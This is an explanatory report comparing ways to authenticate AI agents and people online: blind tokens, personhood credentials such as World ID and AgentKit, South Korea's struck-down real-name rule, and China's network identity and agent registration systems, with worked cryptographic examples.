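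One version relies on RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic is done modulo *N*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original value. In simplified form:

1. Ana's software picks a random token *m* and a second random number *r*. It sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*, which hides *m*.
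2. The issuer checks that she qualifies and raises what it received to the power *d*. The result is *m*^*d* × *r*.
3. Her software divides by *r*. It now has *m*^*d*, which is the issuer's signature on *m*.
4. A website raises the signature to the power *e*, checks that the result is *m*, and makes sure that nobody has spent this token before.

As an example with small numbers, let *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 33 at each step. The software multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The software divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The website cubes 14 and gets 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the website has seen only 5 and 14. With real numbers, which are hundreds of digits long, the two can't match their records even if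 they cooperate, as long as many people hold tokens and nothing else, such as a network address, identifies Ana. The issuer can still limit how many tokens each person gets, for example to ten a day.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) adapts this idea to agents. In their design, an "anchor" vets each agent once and gives it an endorsement that works on many sites. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.

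On its first visit to a site, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing anything else. The site, or a service working with it, then issues a credential that is good for a set number of requests. The proof includes a code computed for that site and period. The code is the same if the agent tries again in that period, which stops it from collecting a second credential. It is different on every other site, so two sites can't use it to link their visitors.

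This anonymity prevents sites from blocking one misbehaving agent or auditing what it has done. They can only limit every agent or reject everyone the anchor has approved. An anchor with three customers gives each of them little anonymity, and a dishonest anchor could tell customers apart by giving each a different key. Rescorla and Barnes caution that their design has not yet had significant security analysis. The IETF (2026) agenda for the working group's July meeting allotted the design 40 minutes, as much as the signature draft, but the group does not appear to have adopted it.

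### One booking under three designs

Suppose Ana makes a restaurant reservation through the software company's agent and gives a friend's name. The table shows what each party learns from the booking itself, leaving aside clues such as network addresses.

| Design | What the restaurant learns | What the operator learns | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator signature | The company's web address and the friend's name | Ana's account and the whole booking | There is no separate issuer |
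| Named delegation | Ana's name from the login service, which agent she uses and what it may do | Ana's account, the whole booking and the permission she gave | Ana's name, which agent she authorised and usually for which restaurant |
| Blind token | That an anchor has approved the agent, that it is within its limit, and the friend's name | Ana's account and the whole booking | Who registered the agent, but not where it goes |

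The operator learns everything in all three designs. Ana can avoid this only by running the agent and its AI model herself, but then she signs requests as the operator and the anchor has to vet her. An anchor that accepts only registered companies would exclude her.

The designs also differ in what the restaurant can do if an agent reserves forty tables and nobody turns up. With an operator signature, the restaurant can complain to the operator or block it. With named delegation, it can pursue the customer. With blind tokens it can do none of these, but limiting the reservations per credential would make the bookings more expensive. If each credential cost $100 and allowed two reservations, forty tables would take twenty credentials and cost $2,000, which might not stop a determined rival.

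For an ordinary reservation, an operator signature gives the restaurant enough information without revealing who Ana is. Named delegation makes sense when the agent needs to use her account, where the restaurant already knows her. Blind tokens suit public pages that many agents read, such as a clinic's opening hours, because the site mainly needs to limit traffic.

### If sites block whatever is unsigned

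Websites have practical reasons to want signatures. The BBC told the July 2025 meeting that bots made 23% of the requests to bbc.com, and that some of its smaller sites were overwhelmed. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) records the worry that a signing standard will lead to a web where every bot may have to authenticate. This would make it harder to launch new bots, which would favour large companies. Some people also fear that sites would use finer controls to keep out accessibility tools and personal agents. Vercel told the same meeting that its bot protection already blocks bots automatically if it can't verify them.

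Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a site can't block everything unsigned. It is more likely to block unsigned visits that look automated, which often include visits from people who use a VPN, Tor or dictation software. Suppose 1,000 visits look automated, of which 600 come from useful bots, 300 from harmful ones and 100 from people. If nobody signs, blocking them all loses the site 700 visits that it wants. Once the useful bots sign, the site can admit them and block the other 400, losing only 100 wanted visits. The site then has a stronger reason to block the 100 people, even though they are no more suspicious than before.

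Meunier and Major, who helped design the protocol, reply that it "neither requires an origin to treat unsigned requests differently" nor gives the site grounds to do so. The charter excludes techniques for detecting bots that don't take part. Mark Nottingham told the July 2025 meeting that the work shouldn't make it harder to introduce new bots or create a central choke point. The draft lets any operator publish a key without permission.

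They can also point out that sites often block network addresses, which shuts out everyone who shares an address with a badly behaved bot. An honest bot on a shared address could use a signature to set itself apart. Rescorla and Barnes go further by withholding the information sites would need to discriminate between approved bots.

The reply is accurate about what a missing signature proves, but websites decide whom to block, and the IETF can't make them follow its reasoning. In its charter, the group committed to producing a document by August 2026 on operating the system, which would also address the effects on the openness of the web. The group does not appear to have finished it.

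The comparison with blocking by address is sound for bots, but signed requests don't help a person on a VPN, who has no operator to sign for her. A blind token could help her, which was the purpose of Privacy Pass, and Rescorla and Barnes note that the same cryptography works for browsers. But someone has to decide which people get tokens. A bot operator can pass an easy test thousands of times, and a stricter test may require proof that each holder is a distinct human.

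## Personhood credentials and World ID

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without identifying them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The person uses a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can trace or match their activity, even if the issuer and the services combine their records. World ID, which relies on iris scans, is the largest system with similar aims. Since March 2026, its users have been able to let AI agents use their proof of personhood.

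Cryptography can largely meet both requirements, but most of the risks to anonymity arise when people enrol or when services start to expect the proof from everyone.

### Labelling people instead of catching machines

The paper's 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities, and other companies and non-profits. They preferred to label humans because they expected most methods of detecting machines to get worse as AI improved. AI agents can solve the puzzles and imitate the mouse movements that websites use to filter out bots, and a site that tightens its filters will also block people who behave like the bots. Watermarks are unreliable because users of a freely available model can remove them. Some deception also involves no AI-written text, such as a network of automated accounts that only repost what real people have written. Websites can ask for a photograph of the user holding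 a driving licence, but the photograph reveals the user's name, and AI can fake it. Phone numbers are weak evidence of a real person because they are easy to collect in bulk.

Even a perfect AI detector would flag some real people. The paper describes a hypothetical man, Bob, who has lost his fluent speech and talks on the phone through an AI copy of his voice. Companies that filter out AI voices to stop scams keep flagging him because his voice is in fact artificial. With a credential, Bob could show that he is a person however he speaks.

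According to Adler and colleagues, AI systems can't pass as human in the physical world or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. But it also shifts the burden of proof to humans. California's law puts the label on the bot, so an honest human doesn't have to do anything. Under a personhood scheme, the human has to enrol somewhere, and a website can't tell whether a visitor without a credential is a person or a program.

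### How Ana proves that she is a person

Adler and colleagues sketch several ways to build the system. One works like this:

1. Ana enrols with an issuer, which checks that she is a person and has not enrolled before. It might ask for an identity document, scan part of her body, or rely on people it already trusts to vouch for her.
2. Her phone creates a secret number and computes a public key from it. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys but never sees the secret.
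3. When a forum asks for proof, her phone computes a tag from her secret and the forum's name. Engineers call this tag a nullifier.
4. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a secret whose public key is on the list.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for the tag in its records. If the tag is new, Ana can open an account.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. Here the forum learns that somebody on the list wants an account, but not who.

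In a small example of how the tag works, 2 stands for the forum's name and 6 for the name of a fertility clinic. The tag is the remainder when the name's number, raised to the power of the user's secret, is divided by 23. Ana's secret is 7, and another user, Ben, has the secret 5.

| User | Secret | Tag at the forum | Tag at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 2 |

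Ana's phone produces 13 for the forum every time, so the forum recognises her when she returns and can refuse her a second account. The clinic sees only 3. To discover that 13 and 3 belong to the same person, the forum and the clinic would have to find a secret that produces both. They could do that in this example by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, but real secrets have more than 70 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to match tags made from them.

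Anyone could send the forum the number 13, so Ana's phone also has to show that it knows the secret behind it. In one classic method:

1. The phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The phone multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3.
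4. The forum computes 2³, which is 8. It then multiplies 16 by 13³ and checks that this also leaves 8.

Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge but not to the others. The forum can't extract the secret from the answer, because it doesn't know which random number the phone added. A full proof extends this exchange to show that the same secret matches some key on the list.

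The issuer can't help the forum identify Ana. It may know which public key is hers, but the proof doesn't reveal which key she used, and nobody can compute her tags without her secret. This protection fails if the issuer supplies an app that quietly sends a copy of the secret to the issuer, which could then work out her tag at every service. Adler and colleagues list as an open question how people without expertise in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises.

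The tag also links everything Ana does at one service. If a witness used such a credential to send tips about two murders to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the police would see the same tag twice and know that one person had sent both. A narrower tag avoids this. World computes its version from the user, the service and the action, according to docs.rs' *world id primitives*, the documentation for part of its software. The police site could therefore treat each murder as a separate action, but the site, not the witness, would decide that. Adler and colleagues suggest that a forum could likewise give each person three accounts that it can't link to one another. A person could then keep one for sensitive questions.

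### What the cryptographers added

The 2024 paper stated its requirements in words and left the mathematics to others. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns such requirements into formal definitions and gives efficient constructions that meet them. It defines security by comparison with an imaginary, fully trusted party that does exactly what the system should do. A construction is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that he couldn't also achieve against that party. The definitions cover resistance to one person posing as many and to linking a person's activity across contexts.

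A personhood credential shows that Ana is a real person, but a restaurant may care more about whether she turns up for her bookings. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore add relationship credentials, which people issue to one another to record real-world dealings. Ana might use zero-knowledge proofs to show that several real people vouch for her without naming them or herself.

The framework assumes that trusted authorities issue the personhood credentials, and no proof about the later steps can correct a mistake at enrolment. If an issuer enrols one man twice or invents 10,000 people, the cryptography will protect the false credentials just as it protects genuine ones.

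### World ID, from the Orb to Zoom

World, formerly called Worldcoin, enrols people with the Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. World uses the images to check that the person is human and that nobody with the same irises has enrolled before. Snow (2026) writes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World built the system by offering people cryptocurrency for a scan.

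World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By its own count, it has now verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, *Clear Human Web*, 2026). That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a website that required World ID today would turn away almost everybody.

World has struggled to sign up ordinary internet users and is now courting companies, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Version 4 of World ID came out in April 2026 with integrations for Zoom and the electronic signature service DocuSign. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that it replaces a credential tied to one device with an account that users can recover and use on several. The new version also introduces single-use tags, so that websites can't match their records of the same user. To recognise a returning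 user, a site can use a separate session identifier, which docs.rs describes as reusable.

In October, World released tools for banks, which *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes as a defence against fraud. The same month, all of Zoom's enterprise customers gained access to World ID, which lets people on a call prove that they are not deepfakes. Anonymity hardly matters in either case, since banks know who their customers are, and colleagues on a work call know each other's names. It would matter far more if Reddit adopted World ID.

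### What regulators objected to

Data protection authorities have acted against World mainly over how it enrols people. In March 2024 Spain's authority ordered it to stop collecting iris data, after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw their consent. Portugal's authority issued a temporary ban the same month on similar grounds.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop collecting face and iris images in May 2024. She considered the images excessive, partly because staff on site could see that each visitor was human. Staff can see that, but not whether the visitor has already enrolled elsewhere. She also thought World kept the images too long, for up to ten years, to train AI models. South Korea's regulator fined World's two organisations about 1.1 billion won that September over their handling of consent and transfers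 of data abroad.

Paying people for scans raised a separate problem, since consent is supposed to be freely given. Brazil's authority banned such payments in January 2025. That May, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, in part because World had induced consent by offering cryptocurrency.

Deletion is the hardest demand to reconcile with a personhood credential. To enforce a limit of one per person, World has to keep some trace of every iris it scans. If it erases a user's trace, that user can enrol again as a new person, and could do so to get around a forum's ban. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority, the lead EU regulator for World, ordered it to offer deletion that complies with the GDPR. World appealed. It splits the code computed from each iris into encrypted fragments held by different organisations, and argues that these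 fragments are anonymous and so fall outside the GDPR.

### One person with a thousand agents

World launched AgentKit in March 2026 to let verified people delegate their proof to AI agents. It works with x402, a payment system for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* sets out the steps:

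1. Ana has her irises scanned at an Orb.
2. She registers her agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain, which links the wallet to her verified identity without giving her name.
3. When the agent contacts a service, it signs a message with the wallet's key.
4. The service checks the signature and looks the wallet up in AgentBook.

Services can then offer human-backed agents free access, a free trial or a discount. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, gives these agents a browser that companies filtering out bots will recognise. The search service Exa gives each person 100 free requests a month for each of two functions, shared among all of that person's agents, according to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*.

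AgentLair (2026), which lets agents send email, gives each verified human three free emails and charges about one cent for each additional email. Suppose Ana runs 1,000 agents, each with its own wallet. AgentBook links all the wallets to the same human, so AgentLair counts the agents' emails together. Ana pays about a cent for the fourth email, even if the agent sending it has never sent one before. If AgentLair counted emails separately for each wallet, she could send 3,000 for free.

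This would hardly stop a spammer, because the other 2,997 emails would cost only $29.97. The limit matters more for scarce goods that a seller wants to share out fairly. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer gives the example of event tickets, which paying agents could buy up. World demonstrated the limit with 500 hats, one per verified person. Agents found the shop and placed the orders, and people with more agents did not get more hats, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*.

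AgentKit seems to give Ana less privacy than World ID. Her World ID tag differs from service to service, but AgentBook links each wallet to what Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent* calls "an anonymous human identifier on-chain". She registers a wallet once for all services, and Exa and AgentLair both look it up in AgentBook to find her identifier. None of these instructions mentions a different identifier for each service. If she has only one, Exa and AgentLair can discover that they share a customer, even if she uses a separate wallet for each. Other people can also read a public blockchain, and a cryptocurrency exchange that sold coins to one of her wallets may know her name. World could fix this by having each agent prove that a human backs it with a tag made for the service it is visiting.

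A restaurant that accepted such proofs could limit each human to two tables and refuse anyone who had failed to turn up before, without asking for a name. It couldn't sue Ana for the empty tables, because the proof doesn't identify her. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on suspension as the penalty. The person linked to an agent also might not be its principal, since a company could have an employee register it. AgentKit therefore doesn't provide principal disclosure, even though it links every agent to a person.

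### A person exists but may not be typing

According to Porcelli, a proof of personhood shows that someone vouches for a browser or program, but not that that person is the one reading. It also doesn't show that the person wrote what is posted. If r/changemyview had required a separate credential for each account, the Zurich researchers would have had far fewer accounts, but readers might have trusted the invented stories more because a real person had vouched for each account.

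A credential also doesn't help a dating site enforce a ban on AI-written messages after its users have signed up. Adler and colleagues accept that such a site would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account active at all hours. People who work nights would then face the false accusations that the credential was meant to prevent.

Services can ask for fresh proof more often, but stronger checks can expose more about the user. World's Face Auth compares the user's face on her own phone, according to *BioBind* (2026), while a draft design for rechecking users does the comparison in a protected part of a cloud server, where software handles the raw images and signs the result. Even a perfect match shows only that the user was at her phone, and she might have been approving something her agent wrote. People can also rent out their proof of personhood. In an earlier system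 called Idena, "puppeteers" paid verified people for their keys, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024).

### What an issuer controls

An issuer decides who gets a credential and how long it lasts, and may also decide which services can use it. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could suppress dissent by denying credentials to its critics. The critics could still post, but readers might mistake them for bots.

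An issuer could also issue credentials to invented people. This would be hard to detect because the privacy that protects real holders also prevents anyone outside the issuer from tracing a credential to its holder. The paper recommends independent audits and published source code, and it asks issuers to store as little about people as they can.

World's commercial ties add to these concerns. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, and runs OpenAI, whose agents are one reason websites want proof of personhood. Three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at OpenAI. The paper's acknowledgments include a Tools for Humanity employee who contributed ideas, though the paper states that it endorses no particular system. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that some of the first financial firms to try World ID on Zoom, or their crypto arms,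 had bought World's cryptocurrency.

The paper's main proposal for limiting the power of issuers is to have several of them. Someone who objects to iris scans could go to an issuer that checks passports, and a person who lost one credential could get another elsewhere. But if a forum accepted three issuers, a determined user could open three accounts. The paper acknowledges that this may not be ideal, but considers it much less of a problem than a user getting 100 credentials.

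Few issuers would probably survive, because websites choose which credentials to accept and may settle on the same one. Porcelli cites research showing that in US states that require age checks, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify visitors. That provider often asks visitors for a face photo or a government ID, along with the site they want to visit.

Porcelli proposes a European system without a new biometric register. EU member states must issue each holder of a digital wallet a set of identity data that is unique within the country. Ana's wallet would show her data to one registered issuer, which would return a limited number of blind tokens for her to use on websites. The websites would not have to register with anyone and would learn only that a person had vouched for the visitor. Wallets don't yet restrict each user to one pseudonym at the issuer, and the limit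 per person won't hold until they do. The state would also keep considerable power, because anyone it refused to give identity data would lose access to the websites.

### People who stay outside

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees find it especially hard to obtain or keep one. People without papers can use an iris scan instead, but not if they live far from an Orb or refuse to be scanned. Vouching suits people who know others who can vouch for them, but it is hard to detect when someone gets a second credential through a separate circle of friends.

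*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that exclusion, theft and coercion may be insurmountable flaws in digital identity. It argues that people should have a right to participate online independently of any identity. One approach it explores is the pseudonym party, where people gather in person at the same time and each receives one token. Nobody can be at two gatherings at once, so the organisers need neither documents nor scans. But people who are ill, at work or in hiding would find it hard to attend.

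Coercion is a particular danger when each person has only one credential. A violent partner who takes someone's phone may be able to use their accounts and lock them out. Adler and colleagues want issuers to let people recover or cancel a credential, and to set short expiry dates to limit the damage. But making replacements easier to get also makes it harder to limit each person to one credential.

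For people who can enrol, the effect on anonymity depends largely on what the credential replaces. A site that now asks for a passport would learn much less about Ana if it accepted a personhood credential instead. A site that now asks for nothing would learn slightly more, and she would first have to identify herself to an issuer or let it scan her eyes. The credential doesn't stop websites from tracking her through her browser or network address. Sites that would never have asked readers for a passport might ask for a credential because it seems harmless.

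A voluntary credential may not stay voluntary for long. Adler and colleagues explain why with an argument from economics. If agents with trustworthy principals gain by showing proof, an agent without it appears to be hiding something, so every agent that can show proof has a reason to. They present this as an advantage in the case of agents. But the argument applies equally to people, and Adler and colleagues concede that readers may discount posts by anyone who chooses not to verify.

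Employers can apply pressure more directly. World offers to install Orbs in its clients' offices so that staff can enrol for Zoom calls, according to Torpey. An employee could in theory refuse to prove that she is human, but she would have to explain why to her manager.

Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional extras instead of a condition for basic access, and keeping vital services open to people without one. Browserbase follows this approach with AgentKit, where an agent without a valid proof still gets a standard browser if it pays. Adler and colleagues also want sites that now verify identity documents to accept personhood credentials instead when they don't strictly need a legal name. They warn that dishonest sites could trick people into uploading identity documents by claiming a credential needs renewing, and think a standard renewal process would make this harder.

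The law may have to enforce some of these limits. India's Supreme Court has ruled that banks can't make customers provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. Adler and colleagues ask whether restrictions on demanding government ID should also apply to personhood credentials that governments issue. If they don't, a website that isn't allowed to ask its readers for a passport could still require a credential based on one.

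## Real-name rules in South Korea and China

A personhood credential can show a website that a user is a real person without anyone learning her name. South Korea and China instead required websites to identify their users. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, a year after hackers stole the details of 35 million users from one company. China still requires real names, but people can register online through a national network identity, which hides their names from websites but not from the police. Chinese state bodies have also built a system that does the same for AI agents, according to a paper by the people who built and run it.

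### South Korea's rule for large websites

Lee (2012), in the Associated Press report *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, traces South Korea's 2007 real-name law to a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. The law first covered websites with more than 300,000 visits a day. The government lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009, which brought in most major sites, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

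Under the law, a commenter had to enter her name and her resident registration number, a 13-digit number that every citizen receives. Once the site confirmed that they matched, she could post under a nickname. Other readers saw only the nickname, but the site kept her name and could give it to investigators, so she was no longer anonymous to the site or the state.

Facebook and Twitter were exempt from South Korea's real-name rule, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube in 2009 to avoid checking names. Koreans could still post by changing their country setting.

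### Whether abuse fell

The government's own counts showed a small fall in malicious comments, from 15.8% of the comments it sampled shortly before the rule took effect to 13.9% shortly afterwards and about 13% in 2008. The counts had no comparison group, so stricter moderation or a change in the news may explain part of the fall.

"Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors" (2012), by Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti, compared what people wrote in online discussions before and after South Korea's real-name rule. Swearing and other abusive language fell by as much as 30% overall, but mostly among people who posted only once or twice. The most frequent posters hardly changed. A similar before-and-after study led by Woo Ji-suk of Seoul National University (2010) found that slander declined only slightly, while far fewer people took part.

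None of these studies can separate the law's effects from those of other changes in those years. Together, they suggest that the law discouraged occasional commenters more than habitual abusers, and some of the people who stopped commenting had probably never abused anyone.

### The theft from Nate and Cyworld

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. They took the details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen files included names, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as encrypted passwords and resident registration numbers. At that time Koreans could almost never change their registration number.

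Korean websites had collected registration numbers for their own purposes before 2007, so the law did not create all of this risk. But it required large sites to keep proof of who had written each post until six months after the post came down. If a post stayed online for ten years, the site had to keep its author's identity for ten and a half.

### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

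Three individuals and the news company Media Today challenged South Korea's real-name rule in the 2012 case translated into English as the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023). All eight judges agreed with them. *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement by the Korean civic group PSPD, lists three rights that the rule violated: users' right to speak anonymously, websites' freedom of the press, and people's right to control their personal information.

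The Court accepted that the state may fight online defamation, but it objected to identifying every commenter in advance to deter a minority. Investigators could already trace an offender through a network address, websites could take down illegal posts, and victims could sue for damages. The rule also shut out people without a registration number, including many foreigners, and drove users to foreign sites that it did not cover. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) reports that the Court found the rule had done little to reduce anonymous defamation. Lee adds that the judges thought people were holding back criticism for fear of punishment.

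South Korea kept some identity checks after the ruling. On the same day, according to PSPD, the Court dismissed a challenge to a telecommunications law on giving users' details to investigators, so investigators could still obtain names that websites held. In 2021 the Court struck down a separate real-name rule for comments on news sites during elections. A year later it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. Someone who wants to criticise a city council on its website may therefore still have to identify herself.

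### China's network identity

Chinese law has long required platforms to know the real names of people who post, although users can usually display a nickname. Each platform keeps its own records, often linked to a phone number, and can leak them. In May 2025, six government departments issued rules for a central identity service as an alternative, run by the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. The rules took effect on July 15. The service had launched in June 2023, with trials in areas such as education and healthcare, according to the China Media Project, a research group.

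According to Wang (2025), in *New measure to ensure online safety*, a user proves her identity to the ministry once and receives a digital certificate and a code of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details. When she opens an account, the platform asks the ministry's service whether she is a real, verified person. In the service's standard mode, the platform receives a confirmation and a reference number. Each person has a different number at every platform, so platforms can't use the numbers to match their records.

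Platforms should not ask someone who registers this way for further personal details in plain text, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. The government presents the system as a way to protect personal information and support the digital economy. The system would help against a theft like the one in South Korea, because hackers would find reference numbers instead of names.

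The draft rules allowed people to apply voluntarily, according to Morgan Lewis' *China’s Proposed Regulations on National Network Identity Authentication Public Services* (2024). *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), by the human rights organisations CHRD and ARTICLE 19, described the same draft as requiring users to register. The law firm's reading fits the text better, but users can only choose between identifying themselves to the police ministry and to each platform, and the police can generally obtain their names from platforms too.

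The rights groups expect the system to restrict expression and make the work of human rights defenders harder, partly because it concentrates control. A critic quoted in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) points out that someone banned from one platform could previously still use others, whereas the authorities could "effectively erase your entire online existence" by revoking a certificate. Revocation would have that full effect only if platforms stopped accepting other proof of identity. The ministry also has to match each platform's reference numbers to people, so it presumably holds a list of the services each user has joined.

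### What China had ordered for AI agents by late 2026

No Chinese law appears to require every AI agent to register or to be linked to a named person. Three government departments issued the main policy document on May 8, 2026, and it mostly sets out what officials should study and develop. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials should "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers. They should also explore ways to trace what agents do in important settings. Regulators can require filing and testing in sensitive sectors, while everyday uses rely more on self-assessment and platform rules. The passage on registration does not mention the people agents act for.

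A series of national standards, GB/Z 185-2026, followed in June. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration provider verifies each agent, opens an account for it and issues a unique identity code and credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. By late July the organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The prefix "GB/Z" marks the standards as guidance, which companies can ignore unless another rule refers to it.

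Other state bodies are building their own systems. In October the China Academy of Information and Communication Technology, a government research institute, opened a trial network that registers agents and checks their identities, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) news item *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. In November the industry ministry moved to require licences for agents preinstalled on phones, according to *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) on the People's Daily website (人民网). Such a duty normally falls on the manufacturer and need not involve identifying the phone's owner.

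### How split-knowledge binding works

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how China might link agents to people. It describes a form of escrowed identity called split-knowledge binding. One government body knows who a person is, another knows which agents belong to her, and the businesses that deal with the agents know neither.

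The ministry's network identity service holds the names. The agents are registered with the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national planning agency, which operates this part through a joint venture. CNNIC, the registry for Chinese domain names, gives agents their addresses. If Ana lived in China and ran her own booking agent, she would set it up as follows:

1. She opens the SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's app. The ministry checks her identity and scans her face.
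2. The ministry tells the SIC that she is a verified person and gives it a reference number, say 58. The SIC issues her a digital identifier without learning her name.
3. She installs the SIC's connector on her own computer. This is the software through which her agent uses the identity system.
4. The agent creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it registers with the SIC. The SIC then signs a credential that links the public key to Ana's identifier.
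5. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

If she adds another agent later, she repeats only the steps for the agent and not the face scan.

When the agent contacts a restaurant that asks for proof, it uses the credential to produce a fresh proof for that request. The restaurant can check that the agent acts for a verified person, and it keeps a record of the proof, which contains neither Ana's name nor the number 58.

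Suppose the agent reserves forty tables and nobody comes. The restaurant can't find out who sent it, but it can report the agent's address to the authorities. If they act, they order the SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent and then order the ministry to say whose number it is. He and colleagues expect only the legal authority to see both answers.

| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
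|---|---|---|
| The ministry's identity service | Number 58 is Ana | Which agents she has |
| The SIC | Which agents belong to number 58 | Who number 58 is |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Anything about its owner |
| The restaurant | The agent's address and its requests | Ana's name and number |

For a company's agents, the state's register of organisations replaces the ministry's service. He and colleagues focus on individuals because company registrations are already largely public.

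### A description without proofs or tests

He and colleagues offer no mathematical proof that the system is secure and no performance measurements. They write that all the mechanisms work in internal testing and that the public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026, but there appears to be no public report of a launch. The state owns the system and outsiders can't inspect the software, so readers have to rely on their description.

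The authors are also assessing their own work. Yifan He heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture, and his co-authors work for state bodies involved in the system. They disclose this and have committed to reporting, if the government allows it, how often agents were misused and how often the authorities traced an owner. They add that a count of zero would prove little, since it could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone uses it.

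The ministry's identity service exists and has a basis in published rules. For the rest of the design, this report relies on He and colleagues. The May policy document does not mention split-knowledge binding, and it is unclear how CNNIC's addresses relate to the identity codes in the national standards. He and colleagues say that linking an agent to a person is voluntary under current law. They acknowledge that the pressure to do it will grow as more services demand proof, and that they don't know whether a later law will make it compulsory.

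### Protection against companies and strangers

The system would protect Ana better than showing an identity card would. The restaurant would never receive her name, so it couldn't sell or lose it. The SIC would store records of agents separately from the ministry's records of names, so a thief who copied only one set couldn't tell whose agent was whose. South Korean websites kept a user's name together with her posts, so a single break-in could expose both.

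The restaurant and a fertility clinic could still discover that they share a customer, because Ana's agent shows the same public address everywhere. Their combined records may describe only one household. World ID avoids this by giving each service a different tag. If Ana used a separate agent for each errand, businesses could not connect the agents through the identity system, but the SIC could still link them into a profile because they all belong to number 58. He and colleagues mention that giving each agent a different number would prevent this. They did not adopt that design, which would make it harder to cut off all of a person's agents at once.

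The protection also leaves the people an agent harms with less recourse. In an American court, the restaurant could sue Ana as an unknown defendant and ask a judge to unmask her. Under this system, it depends on officials taking up its complaint. It also can't effectively ban Ana, because she can return with a new agent. He and colleagues defend the system by arguing that watching, rating and restricting agents may all be useful, but only a path to a responsible person gives a victim a legal remedy. That argument is persuasive for serious fraud, but for a missed dinner, a limit on bookings per person would help the restaurant more, and a personhood credential can provide one without anyone storing the person's name.

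Tracing an agent can also lead to the wrong person, since someone may have paid or forced the registered owner to lend her identity. She can register any number of agents with a single face scan.

### Who can put the two halves together

He and colleagues acknowledge that a government with power over both bodies can identify anyone. No technical control would block an improper request, and the law might permit bulk requests. Neither body would tell Ana that someone had looked her up. Each may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to check whether the authorities are abusing the system.

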